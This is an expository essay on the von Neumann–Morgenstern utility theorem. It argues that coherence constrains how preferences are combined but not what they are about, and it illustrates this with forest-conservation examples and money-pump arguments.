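# What von Neumann–Morgenstern Coherence Requires of Preferences, and Why It Does Not Fix What They Are About

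## What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem says and what it leaves open

The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how agents choose, or ought to choose, when the results of their choices are uncertain. Suppose an agent's preferences among its options obey a few rules of consistency. According to the theorem, the agent then chooses as if it assigned a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome and took the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the result in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and added the full derivation as an appendix to the second edition.

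Decision theorists often call such a ranking coherent. Whether a coherent agent must pursue pleasant experiences depends on the theorem's assumptions, especially those about the things the agent ranks. Readers can easily conclude that it must, because "utility" meant pleasure long before it meant these numbers.

### Preferences, lotteries and the four axioms

Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. The drinks are *outcomes*, the basic things that the person's preferences rank. The ranking alone doesn't show how strong the preferences are. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives two sets of utilities that fit this ranking equally well: 3, 2 and 1 for tea, coffee and milk, or 100, 0 and −8.

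Von Neumann and Morgenstern went further by introducing chance. They imagine offering this person either a cup of coffee or a glass with an equal chance of containing tea or milk. If the utilities of tea, coffee and milk are 3, 2 and 1, the glass averages 2, the same as the coffee. If they are 100, 0 and −8, the glass averages 46, well above the coffee's 0. The person's answer therefore rules out at least one of the two sets.

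The glass is a *lottery*, a probability distribution over outcomes. A sure cup of coffee counts as a lottery too, with all its probability on one outcome. Mixing two lotteries p and q gives a third, αp + (1 − α)q, which is a chance α of playing p and otherwise q. Write p ≽ q when the agent finds p at least as good as q, p ≻ q when it strictly prefers p, and p ∼ q when it is indifferent. The four axioms are then:

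- *Completeness*: for any p and q, either p ≽ q or q ≽ p (or both). The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- *Transitivity*: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- *Independence*: for any r and any α above 0 and up to 1, p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r. Mixing the same thing into both sides leaves the ranking as it was.
- *Continuity*: if p ≻ q ≻ r, then some α and β strictly between 0 and 1 give αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q and q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r.

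Independence requires that someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefer a 60% chance of tea to a 60% chance of coffee when the other 40% is a chance of milk in both cases. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of one outweighs everything else in a gamble.

The axioms vary between presentations. Von Neumann and Morgenstern have no separate independence axiom. Their axioms govern an abstract "system *U* of entities" with an ordering and an operation of combining. Because prospects the agent is indifferent between count as the same entity, swapping one for another inside a combination makes no difference. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a fifth axiom, requiring the agent to be indifferent between a lottery over lotteries and a single lottery with the same final probabilities. This holds automatically when a lottery is defined as a probability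 distribution, as it is here.

Every axiom is open to dispute. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it an open question of fact whether people can always compare two alternatives, as completeness requires, and they mention a more complicated theory, with many-dimensional utilities, for people who cannot. In well-known experiments, people's choices violate independence. Philosophers defend transitivity with the money pump, in which a trader leads someone with circular preferences through a series of swaps that leaves them poorer. These arguments are about whether agents are or should be coherent, and a person can take either side without any view on what outcomes consist of.

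### The theorem and how to find a utility

Let X be a finite set of outcomes. If an agent's preferences over lotteries on X satisfy the four axioms, then some function u assigns a real number to each outcome in such a way that

p ≽ q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x),

where p(x) is the probability that lottery p gives to outcome x, and the sums run over all of X. This is a representation theorem: it shows that preferences of a certain kind have a certain numerical description.

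The converse also holds. If any numbers are assigned to the outcomes and lotteries are ranked by their averages, the ranking will satisfy all four axioms. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) accordingly describes the axioms as necessary and sufficient for an expected utility function to exist. The converse gets less attention than the theorem's other half, but it matters more for what coherent preferences can be about, because it places no restriction on the numbers.

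Decision analysts measure utilities with a method called the standard gamble. Suppose a person likes tea best, coffee next, and milk least. The analyst assigns tea a utility of 1 and milk a utility of 0, then asks what chance of tea, with milk otherwise, would be exactly as good as a sure cup of coffee. If the answer is 70%, coffee has utility 0.7. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* extends the method to outcomes beyond the original range. If the person prefers hot chocolate to tea, and a sure cup of tea is as good as a half chance of chocolate and a half chance of milk, then chocolate must have utility 2, because the average of 2 and 0 is tea's utility of 1.

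The values 1 and 0 were arbitrary. If u represents an agent's preferences, so does any function v(x) = a·u(x) + c with a greater than 0, and no other function does. Utility is like temperature on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so it means nothing to call the second temperature twice the first. Likewise, it means nothing to say that tea has twice the utility of chocolate or of anything else. Ratios between differences stay the same on every admissible scale, so coffee always lies 70% of the way from milk to tea. Von Neumann and Morgenstern warn that their numbers give no basis for comparing one person with another. The 0.7 also does not measure how much the person enjoys coffee, since a cautious drinker might insist on a high chance of tea before giving up a sure cup of something merely tolerable.

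### Why the proof works for outcomes of any kind

The proof turns the standard gamble into a general procedure. Because the ranking is complete and transitive and there are finitely many outcomes, there is a best outcome b and a worst outcome w. If the agent is indifferent between b and w, it is indifferent between everything, and giving every outcome utility 0 represents its preferences. Otherwise b ≻ w, and the argument has four steps.

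1. Gambles between b and w get better as the chance of b rises. This comes from independence: since b ≻ w, shifting some probability from w to b, and leaving the rest alone, always improves the gamble.
2. Each outcome x has exactly one matching gamble. For an x strictly between b and w, take all the chances of b at which the gamble beats x, and let α* be the lower limit of those chances. If the gamble at α* still beat x, then by continuity one with a slightly smaller chance would beat it too, and α* would not be the limit. If the gamble at α* fell short of x, then by continuity so would one with a slightly larger chance, and again α* would not be the limit. By completeness only indifference remains. Call this chance u(x). By step 1 no other chance will match.
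3. Any lottery p is as good as a single gamble between b and w. Replace each outcome in p with its matching gamble; by independence the agent is indifferent to each replacement. Multiplying the probabilities through leaves a chance of Σ p(x)u(x) of getting b, and otherwise w.
4. By step 1 the agent ranks these gambles by their chance of b. So it ranks lotteries by Σ p(x)u(x), which is expected utility.

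Suppose a lottery gives a 20% chance of tea, a 50% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of milk. Coffee is as good as a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of milk, so the whole lottery is as good as a 55% chance of tea (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) and a 45% chance of milk.

The uniqueness clause follows from the matching gambles. If a second function v represents the same preferences, it must give each outcome x the same expected value as x's matching gamble, so v(x) = v(w) + u(x)(v(b) − v(w)). The values of v at b and w therefore determine all its other values.

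None of the steps depended on the outcomes being drinks. They would also work for states of a coastline, or for moods, because they require only that the agent can rank the outcomes and that the outcomes can be assigned probabilities. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* says explicitly, when it sets up the method, that the "rewards" to which the agent assigns utilities may be lumps of money, bundles of goods or pleasant sensations.

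*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) writes the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof against its declared assumptions. This lets readers check whether the proof relies on an unstated premise about prizes or satisfactions. Li's only assumptions about the set of outcomes are that it is finite, that it is not empty, and that there is always a definite answer to whether two of its members are the same. Li's own examples are a car, cash and a vacation; trips to Paris, Rome and a remote village; and four technology stocks. Li leaves infinite sets of outcomes for later work.

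Li's formalisation establishes somewhat less than the paper's title suggests. Li describes the proof as complete, but according to Li's appendix, the printed code for the existence half constructs u and establishes its basic properties, and Li then outlines steps 3 and 4 in ordinary prose. A more serious flaw is that the continuity axiom, as printed, also covers cases where q ties with p or with r. Suppose p ≻ r and let q be p itself. Li's axiom then yields a mixture of p and r that is strictly better than p, while independence implies that every such mixture is strictly worse. Read literally, Li's axioms therefore fit only an agent that is indifferent between everything. This is easy to repair by substituting the usual axiom, given above, which applies only when p ≻ q ≻ r. But because of these problems, support for the theorem has to come mainly from the ordinary proof, and Li's list of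 declarations is best read as a clear statement of what a formal version has to mention. Parsert and Kaliszyk had already published a formalisation in Isabelle, a different proof assistant.

Before anyone can apply the theorem, someone must decide whether two descriptions refer to one outcome or two. The mathematics is the same either way. Suppose a tea drinker could never tell a certain substitute from real tea. If the problem lists real tea and the substitute as separate outcomes, a coherent agent may prefer real tea. If it lists them as a single outcome, "the taste of tea", it cannot represent any preference between them.

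### How "utility" changed its meaning

The word "utility" had an earlier meaning. The encyclopedia article *Utility* traces it to Ferdinando Galiani, who in 1750 defined it as a thing's capacity "to procure us felicity", and to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who defined it as "that property in any object, whereby it tends to produce benefit". Bentham understood benefit as pleasure and the absence of pain, and many later economists used "utility" for the pleasure itself. In this older sense, the claim that people maximise utility is a claim about how they feel.

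That claim became a problem once economists asked how to measure the feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vilfredo Pareto argued that, without an accurate way to measure pleasure, social scientists should compare only more and less. Preference thereby replaced pleasure as the basic notion. In the 1930s John Hicks and Roy Allen went further and wanted to remove numerical utility from economics altogether, to rid the subject of psychological hedonism. They still treated a preference as a mental evaluation that a person had before choosing, rather than as bare behaviour, but it no longer had to be an evaluation of pleasures.

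Von Neumann and Morgenstern (and, earlier but with less notice, the philosopher Frank Ramsey) brought back numerical utility with a new meaning. Von Neumann and Morgenstern say they have "practically defined" it as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". On this definition, tea has a higher utility than coffee because the person prefers it, so explaining the preference by the utility would be circular. The formula was already old. Daniel Bernoulli had proposed in the eighteenth century that people value a gamble by the average of the logarithm of their wealth, and HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* calls his hypothesis and von Neumann and Morgenstern's formally identical but different in interpretation. Someone who moves from "rational agents maximise utility" to "rational agents maximise pleasure" has switched from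 the new meaning of utility to the old one.

Some philosophers think von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities bear on how well people's lives go. The economist John Harsanyi used these utilities in an argument for utilitarianism, and Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that he had never connected them with well-being. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by denying that "well-being" has a precise quantitative meaning of its own that the utilities could fail to match. If Greaves is right, the utilities might supply a scale for well-being, but that would leave open whether well-being consists in pleasant experience, in getting what one wants, or in something else.

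### What von Neumann and Morgenstern took preferences to be about

Von Neumann and Morgenstern first describe the objects of preference as "any two objects", then immediately correct this to "any two imagined events". They place these events in the future and want all logically possible alternatives to be admissible. They add that utilities attach to such events "whatever they may be". An event in this sense could be a change in someone's feelings or in the weather.

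Other passages in the same chapter sound more hedonistic. For their economics, von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that everyone's aim is money, and they treat money as identical with whatever "satisfaction" or "utility" each participant desires. They describe the isolated Robinson Crusoe as seeking maximum satisfaction, and at one point they refer to "utilities experienced by one person". They also base the measurement of utility on an "immediate sensation of preference".

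Von Neumann and Morgenstern do not offer a theory of what people want. They call their standpoint on utility "mainly opportunistic" and present the assumption about money as a simplification that lets them get on with the theory of games. Their remark about sensation is easy to misread. They describe a sensation of preferring one event to another, and the preference is for the event, not for a sensation. Their favourite comparison is with heat, where measurement began with one body feeling warmer than another and ended with a scale that describes the bodies. Likewise, a person can notice a preference through a feeling, and the preference can still be about something outside that person.

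### Two kinds of hedonism

"Hedonism" can refer to two easily confused claims. Psychological hedonism is the claim that people ultimately want only pleasant experiences for themselves and freedom from unpleasant ones. The economists of the 1930s wanted to be rid of this doctrine. The other claim is that pleasant experience is the only thing that is ultimately good for an agent, or the only thing it is ultimately rational for the agent to want. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. For example, they might think that people care about many things but would be wiser to care only about how their lives feel, or that people pursue only their own pleasure and are mistaken to do so.

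Coherence alone seems unlikely to establish the psychological claim. The theorem applies only if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, and even if every human being's preferences did, we would still need observation to discover what human beings prefer. The claim about rationality is harder to dismiss, since many decision theorists regard the axioms as requirements of reason, and a requirement of reason might have surprising consequences. But by the converse half of the theorem, any assignment of numbers to outcomes produces a coherent ranking. The numbers can depend only on the pleasantness of the agent's experiences, or they can differ between two outcomes the agent would experience identically. An argument from coherence to hedonism therefore needs a further premise about what goes into the set of outcomes or when two outcomes count as different.

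## Two coherent agents, one who cares about a forest and one who cares about believing in it

Suppose an agent lives a thousand miles from an old forest that a logging company wants to cut down. The agent will never go there, and the forest's fate will not affect the agent's health, income or neighbours. The agent must make a choice that affects both whether the forest survives and what the agent will believe about it afterwards. A drug then erases all memory of the choice, and no later news corrects a false belief.

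The table names the four possible outcomes and lists the utilities that three agents assign to them.

| Outcome | The forest | The agent's belief | Conservationist | Hedonist | Mixed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | stands | it stands | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False alarm | stands | loggers felled it | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| False comfort | felled | it stands | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Bad news | felled | loggers felled it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

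Nothing else about the forest affects the agent, so the agent's later experiences depend only on the belief. Believing that the forest stands feels the same whether the belief is true or false, and so does believing that it has gone. Suppose also that the first belief is pleasant and the second painful.

The conservationist cares only about whether the forest stands, so her preferences are world-directed, while the hedonist cares only about how he will feel. The mixed agent cares about both, though more about the forest. It assigns a false alarm a utility of 0.7, which means it is indifferent between a false alarm and a gamble with a 70% chance of good news and a 30% chance of bad news. The forest's survival adds 0.7 to this agent's utility if the agent believes the forest has gone and 0.8 if the agent believes it stands.

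The example includes the drug because an agent who remembered choosing false comfort could not be comforted by it. *Preference*, a later chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes a similar difficulty. Suppose you want peace in Syria and you also want to be able to play the piano. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method would have you compare peace in Syria with a lottery that gives a one-in-four chance of peace and a three-in-four chance of being able to play the piano. If someone actually offered you that choice, your beliefs about the world would change. The chapter therefore distinguishes what an agent would choose if offered the options from how the agent ranks them given its present beliefs. The forest preferences are rankings of this kind.

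### How the three agents choose

Suppose each agent has money to donate and can choose between two organizations. One is a ranger service that protects the forest well but sends no reports, so its donors often come to believe the worst about the forest. The other is a firm that does little for the forest but is very good at reassuring people about it.

| | Rangers | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Good news | 30% | 40% |
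| False alarm | 50% | 0% |
| False comfort | 0% | 50% |
| Bad news | 20% | 10% |

For the conservationist, paying the rangers has an expected utility of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 and paying for reassurance has 0.4, so she pays the rangers. For the hedonist, the rangers have an expected utility of 0.3 and reassurance has 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so he pays the firm. For the mixed agent, the rangers have 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65 and reassurance has 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so it also pays the rangers.

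Suppose the rangers are less effective, and the chances become 10% good news, 50% false alarm and 40% bad news. The conservationist still prefers the rangers, by 0.6 to 0.4, but the mixed agent now values them at only 0.45 and switches to reassurance.

The three agents rank these lotteries differently only because some of them carry a chance of a mistaken belief. All three assign 1 to good news and 0 to bad news, so if those were the only possible outcomes, they would rank every lottery identically. Many everyday choices are probably close to this, since people who save something usually find out that they did. Watching someone make such choices, however consistently, will not reveal whether they are a conservationist or a hedonist.

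### Why renaming outcomes preserves coherence

If you exchange the two middle entries in the conservationist's column, you get the hedonist's column. The same exchange works on lotteries. For any lottery p, let p* be the lottery that gives false alarm the probability p gave to false comfort, gives false comfort the probability p gave to false alarm, and leaves the other two alone. Write ≽ for the conservationist's ranking and ≽′ for the hedonist's. Then

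p ≽′ q if and only if p* ≽ q*.

For example, the hedonist values the ranger lottery at 0.3. The exchange turns it into a 30% chance of good news, a 50% chance of false comfort and a 20% chance of bad news, which the conservationist also values at 0.3.

The proof relies mainly on the fact that mixing two lotteries and then exchanging gives the same result as exchanging first and then mixing: (αp + (1 − α)r)* = αp* + (1 − α)r*. This holds because a mixture averages the probabilities of each outcome separately, whatever the outcome's name. Assuming the conservationist's ranking satisfies the four axioms, we consider each axiom in turn.

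- *Completeness.* For any p and q, p* and q* are lotteries too, so the conservationist ranks them one way or the other. The hedonist therefore ranks p and q.
- *Transitivity.* If p ≽′ q and q ≽′ r, then p* ≽ q* and q* ≽ r*. Her ranking is transitive, so p* ≽ r*, which means that p ≽′ r.
- *Independence.* p ≽′ q holds exactly when p* ≽ q*. By her independence, that holds exactly when αp* + (1 − α)r* ≽ αq* + (1 − α)r*. These two mixtures are the exchanged versions of αp + (1 − α)r and αq + (1 − α)r, so the hedonist ranks the unexchanged mixtures the same way as p and q.
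- *Continuity.* If p ≻′ q ≻′ r, then p* ≻ q* ≻ r*. Her continuity supplies an α and a β for the exchanged lotteries, and the same α and β work for his.

Making the exchange twice restores the original lottery, so the argument also works in the other direction, from the hedonist to the conservationist, and if either agent is coherent, both are. The argument doesn't depend on how one words the axioms. Li, for example, states independence as two clauses, one for strict preference and one for indifference, and each carries over in the same way.

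The converse half of the theorem already implied that both agents are coherent, because it allows any utilities. The renaming argument reaches the same conclusion without using utilities, and it checks each axiom separately, so someone who rejects completeness, for example, can drop that step and keep the others. The argument also covers any future axiom that concerns only ranking and mixing and treats all outcomes alike. An axiom that the hedonist satisfied and the conservationist violated would have to refer to what happens in the outcomes.

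A critic could reply that whether a preference is rational should depend on what happens in the outcomes. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, uses the name "moderate Humeanism" for the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. The view goes back to David Hume, who saw nothing irrational in preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". Anti-Humeans think that some preferences are irrational even on their own. A hedonist about rationality is an extreme anti-Humean, who thinks that only one ultimate aim is rational. The renaming argument does not refute this position, but it does mean that the hedonist has to argue for it from something other than the four axioms.

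### The premise of experience-indifference

The most important thing the hedonist has to add is experience-indifference. In full:

*For any two outcomes x and y, if the agent's experiences would be identical in x and in y, then the agent must be indifferent between x and y.*

"Identical" here means that nothing the agent ever feels, notices or seems to remember would differ between the two. In the forest case, the premise requires indifference between good news and false comfort, and between false alarm and bad news. The hedonist meets both requirements and the conservationist meets neither. She is coherent if he is, so experience-indifference cannot follow from the axioms. If we swap false comfort and false alarm in the premise, it instead requires the agent to be indifferent whenever the forest's fate is the same, which is true of the conservationist but not the hedonist.

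Independence lets us replace any outcome in a lottery with another that the agent finds equally good. So if an agent is experience-indifferent, meaning indifferent between outcomes that feel the same, only the probabilities of the various experiences can affect its ranking of lotteries. For such an agent, the rangers are a 30% chance of believing that the forest stands, and reassurance is a 90% chance. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the term "uniform utility" for a state of affairs when the agent does not care how it comes about. Experience-indifference requires every complete course of experience to have uniform utility. For the conservationist, the forest's standing has uniform utility instead, and for the mixed agent neither does.

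Defending the premise by saying that a difference the agent never notices cannot matter to her is circular. "Matter to her" could mean "affect how her life feels" or "be something she cares about". The forest's fate doesn't affect how the conservationist's life feels, but that gives her a reason to be indifferent to it only if how her life feels is all she cares about, which is what the premise was supposed to establish.

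A psychological hedonist might deny that the conservationist could exist. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers a soldier who knowingly chooses a painful death to save her comrades. Psychological hedonists, as the textbook presents them, say that anyone who makes such a sacrifice mistakenly thinks she will be better off for it. This explanation is harder to believe in the forest case, because the description of the problem includes the agent's future feelings. Still, a real person might not absorb the description, or might choose the rangers for the pleasure she feels before the drug works. The textbook answers that psychological hedonism is at most a contingent fact about humans. We can easily imagine agents with other motives, and the axioms apply to them too.

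The other possible reply is that the conservationist is conceivable but irrational. Suppose we accept a selfish standard of rationality on which she does go wrong. According to the textbook, if an agent who gives up some of her own good to reduce the pain of others is at fault, the fault lies in her goals. The same seems true of the conservationist, since she has no false beliefs about the lotteries and picks the one that best serves her aim. If we defined utility as pleasure, we would have to say that she had failed to maximise expected utility, and so blame her reasoning for what is wrong, if anything is, with her goals.

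### Pleasantness, and how much of it

Even an agent who accepts experience-indifference need not be a hedonist. A fourth agent, the mourner, wants to grieve for the forest whether or not it has gone, and so assigns 1 to false alarm and bad news and 0 to the other two. This agent cares only about experience, satisfies all four axioms, and prefers the painful experience to the pleasant one. The mourner is unusual, but people do choose harrowing films over cheerful ones, and some may want the harrowing experience for its own sake rather than for any pleasure in it. In a lecture on his method, the economist Gary Becker (1992) says that it assumes people maximise welfare as they themselves conceive it, "whether they be selfish, altruistic, loyal, spiteful, or masochistic".

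An agent can also dislike pain and still coherently choose it. The textbook describes someone with two basic desires, to be free from pain and to be admired by other people. Being admired without pain has utility 5, being admired in pain has 1, having neither pain nor admiration has 0, and being in pain without admiration has −5. Pain makes things worse for this person whether or not they are admired, but they still prefer being admired in pain to having neither.

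So hedonism needs the further premise that the agent prefers the more pleasant of any two experiences and is indifferent between equally pleasant ones. This premise would imply little without experience-indifference, because an agent who also cares about the forest has no single ranking of experiences to which it could apply. Given both premises and the axioms, the agent's utility always rises with the pleasantness of its experience. An agent with these preferences might still not be a hedonist as defined here, for example if it valued pleasure as a sign of divine favour.

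A hedonist's utilities need not measure pleasure. Suppose, as the textbook does for the sake of argument, that a single number can represent how much pleasure an agent has, and let a hedonist's utility be the square root of that number. He can have a quiet evening that gives him 36 units of pleasure, or go to a party that has an equal chance of giving him 100 units or 0. The party offers more pleasure on average, 50 units, but its expected utility is half of 10 plus half of 0, which is 5, and the quiet evening has a utility of 6. He therefore stays at home, and he would do so for any evening that gave him more than 25 units, since 25 units have a utility of 5.

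This man ranks sure outcomes purely by how pleasant they are, and he maximises expected utility. But he is risk-averse about pleasure, so he violates what the textbook calls the "MEP Principle", that rational agents maximise their expected degree of pleasure. That principle follows from hedonism only if we also assume that the agent is risk-neutral about its own pleasure, and the axioms require neither risk neutrality nor an interest in pleasure.

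The square root could reflect either that each extra unit of pleasure matters less to him than the one before, or that he dislikes risk as such. Economists have long debated the same question about money. Many think that expected utility theory ties a person's attitude to risk to the declining value of each extra pound. In *What's in a u?*, Alaoui and Penta (2025) argue that a person's attitude to risk depends on both the value of extra money and a separate, independent attitude to "pure risk". If something similar is true of pleasure, a hedonist's utilities will reflect his attitude to risk as well as what he enjoys.

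The example assumes that pleasure comes in amounts we could measure without looking at the man's gambles. Greaves raises a doubt about whether "well-being" has a precise quantitative meaning of its own, and the same doubt may apply to "amount of pleasure". If so, we could choose to measure pleasure by the man's gambles. A sure 25 would then count as half of 100, and he would be neutral towards risk by definition. This would remove the gap between utility and pleasure for someone who is already a hedonist, but it would give the conservationist no reason to become one.

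### What remains forbidden

All this may make the theorem look empty. If it is equally happy with the conservationist, the hedonist, the mourner and the mixed agent, it seems to say nothing about how anyone should choose. But the theorem restricts combinations of preferences, and once the outcomes are fixed the restrictions are severe. Suppose we know that an agent likes good news best and bad news least. Two standard gambles, one for false alarm and one for false comfort, then determine how it must rank every possible lottery over the four outcomes. Given the utilities in the first table, for instance:

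- The conservationist may not prefer a 79% chance of good news and a 21% chance of false comfort to an 80% chance of false alarm and a 20% chance of bad news. The first would guarantee her a lifetime of pleasant belief, but it gives the forest a slightly worse chance (0.79 against 0.8).
- The hedonist may not prefer an 80% chance of false alarm and a 20% chance of bad news to a 1% chance of false comfort and a 99% chance of bad news. For him the first is worth 0 and the second 0.01, even though the second condemns the forest for certain.
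- The mixed agent may not prefer an even chance of false alarm or false comfort (0.45) to an even chance of good news or bad news (0.5). The forest has the same chance of surviving in both, and so does the pleasant belief, but this agent gives extra weight to having the two together.

Coherence rules out some combinations of preferences whatever the utilities. A coherent agent who prefers false alarm to false comfort cannot reverse that preference when each comes with the same 50% chance of bad news. It also cannot prefer false alarm to false comfort, false comfort to bad news, and bad news to false alarm. The descriptions of the outcomes must stay fixed, because an agent could otherwise avoid these violations by redescribing the outcomes after every choice. Someone who cares only about how life feels can also be incoherent. If they prefer calm to amusement, amusement to excitement, and excitement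 to calm, they violate transitivity.

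## The money pump applied to world-directed and experience-directed preferences

The money pump is the usual argument that circular preferences are irrational, and it might seem to support hedonism. If an agent loses out by caring about both a forest and its own feelings, it may do better to drop one of the two concerns, and its feelings may look like the safer one to keep.

### The dean's three contracts

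*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with a story set in 1955. A university has offered you a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean also offers an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). You prefer A to B because it carries more prestige for only slightly less money, and you prefer B to C for the same reason. But you prefer C to A because it pays much more. You pay the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. You now have your original contract and $60 less, and the dean is offering you C again.

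The example goes back to a paper that Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes their version, in which a department head charges a "Mr. S." $25 a time. In what Gustafsson treats as the standard form of the argument, only the last trade costs anything:

1. You hold A. An exploiter offers you C for it, and you accept because you prefer C.
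2. The exploiter offers you B for C, and you accept because you prefer B.
3. The exploiter offers you A− for B, where A− is the same as A except that you have a little less money. You still prefer A− to B, so you accept.

You have paid for A when you could have kept it for free. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers A to B prefers it by some margin, so some price, perhaps a tiny one, is worth paying. This assumption rules out escaping the pump by refusing ever to pay.

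The payment need not be money. Gustafsson says that freely losing money isn't irrational if you don't prefer having more of it. He only needs A− to be a *souring* of A, meaning an option that is certainly worse than A in some respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. For a conservationist, A− could be A with fewer trees. For a hedonist, it could be A without a ticket to a concert he would have enjoyed, but not A without a dollar whose absence he would never feel.

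Gustafsson's definition of a *final outcome*, "a description of the world that captures everything that the agent cares about", also allows for both kinds of preference. For a hedonist, a description of his own feelings would be enough. For a conservationist, the description has to include the forest, and leaving it out can make it look as if she is being money-pumped when she is not. Suppose she is about to get false comfort (loggers fell the forest but she believes it stands), and she pays $20 to get good news instead (the forest stands and she believes it does). If we described only her feelings, she would seem to have paid for the outcome she already had. By Gustafsson's definition, she has paid for a different final outcome, which she prefers.

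### A cycle between the forest and the belief

To see whether the pump favours either kind of agent, we need someone who cares about both the forest and their own feelings, and whose preferences go round in a circle. Consider three outcomes:

- **A:** the whole forest stands, but you will believe that loggers felled it.
- **B:** loggers fell the whole forest, but you will believe that it stands.
- **C:** half of the forest stands, and you will know it.

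A is the false alarm from the earlier example and B is the false comfort, and the drug again erases your memory once the trading is over. Suppose it is more pleasant to believe that the forest is intact than to know that half of it is left, and more pleasant to know that half is left than to believe that it is all gone. Then in every comparison, the outcome that is better for the forest is less pleasant for you.

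| Comparison | Better for the forest | More pleasant | First cycle | Opposite cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | B |
| B or C | C | B | B | C |
| C or A | A | C | C | A |

Someone with the first cycle prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. They choose based on the forest in one comparison and on their feelings in the other two. This isn't an especially strange way to think. They would have these preferences if they chose based on the forest whenever more than half of it was at stake, and otherwise went by their feelings, using the forest to break ties. The professor similarly chooses by salary when the difference in pay is large and by prestige when it is small.

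You start with a contract for A. The logging company offers you C, and you accept because you will feel better. It then offers you B, and you accept because you will feel better still. Finally, it offers you A−, which leaves the whole forest standing except for one oak and returns your future belief to the painful one. You accept because nearly the whole forest is at stake. You end up with the terms you started with, except that the company has gained an oak.

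### Which preference to give up

If the argument works, you should not have all three preferences. Reversing any one of them breaks the cycle. Becoming indifferent in one comparison is not enough, because preferring A to B and B to C while being indifferent between C and A still violates transitivity. Leaving ties aside, there are six consistent ways to rank the three outcomes.

| Ranking, best first | Reversals from the first cycle | Reversals from the opposite cycle |
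|---|---|---|
| B, C, A (the hedonist's) | 1 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 2 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 2 |
| A, C, B (the conservationist's) | 2 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 1 |

If you start with the first cycle, you can become a hedonist about these outcomes by reversing only your preference for A over B. To rank them as the conservationist does, you have to reverse the other two preferences. A hedonist might therefore claim that the money pump favours hedonism, at least for anyone who wants to change as few preferences as possible.

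But someone with the first cycle could also reach either of two other rankings by changing one preference, and both belong to agents who care about the forest as well as their feelings. The mixed agent of the earlier example gave a false alarm a utility of 0.7 and false comfort 0.2. If it gives C a utility of 0.8, its ranking is C, A, B. If it thinks half a forest is hardly worth having and gives C only 0.1, its ranking is A, B, C. Adopting either ranking would stop the logging company from getting more free oaks.

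The hedonist's advantage over the conservationist also disappears if you start from the opposite cycle, in which you prefer B to A, A to C, and C to B. You would have these preferences if you let your feelings decide between joy and grief, and otherwise went by the forest. Reaching the conservationist's ranking now takes one reversal, of the preference for B over A, while reaching the hedonist's takes two. The numbers must change places because exchanging the names of A and B turns the first cycle into the opposite cycle and the hedonist's ranking into the conservationist's. The earlier proof used this same exchange of false alarm and false comfort to turn one coherent agent into the other.

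It is also unclear why the number of reversals should matter. You might hold your preference for A over B much more firmly than the other two, and being pumped would be no reason to sacrifice it. However, a small change may be likely. Katja Grace, writing about artificial agents in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), suggests that agents which become more coherent will tend to end up close to where they started, only less conflicted. If she is right, an agent's original preferences will influence which ranking it settles on. Someone who began with the first cycle might well become a hedonist, and someone who began with the opposite cycle a conservationist. Grace adds that the threat of loss may change nothing, because the agent has to notice the problem, think it worth fixing and be able to alter its preferences.

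Caring about only one kind of thing doesn't protect someone from the money pump either. Someone who cares only about experience, but has cyclic preferences among calm, amusement and excitement, could give up a concert ticket and end up with the same calm evening they started with. Someone who cares only about wildlife could prefer saving the owls to saving the otters, the otters to the orchids, and the orchids to the owls. A trader could lead them through a similar cycle of trades, leaving them with their original option and fewer trees.

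### Trading with foresight

The standard pump has a well-known weakness, which is that the agent may refuse to trade. According to Levy, Frederic Schick suggested that Mr. S. might realize what is happening and stop trading, and Edward McClennen suggested that he might resolve in advance to avoid any trades that would lead to his being exploited. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard version. He requires the agent to know every offer in advance, which lets it use *backward induction*, meaning that it predicts its later choices and takes them into account in its earlier ones.

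Suppose you have the first cycle and know what the logging company is planning. You can predict that if you hold B at the end, you will give up an oak to get A−. Accepting B in the second trade would therefore leave you with A−. You prefer C to A−, so you will refuse. The first trade is then a choice between A and C. You take C, turn down the next offer, and give up no oaks.

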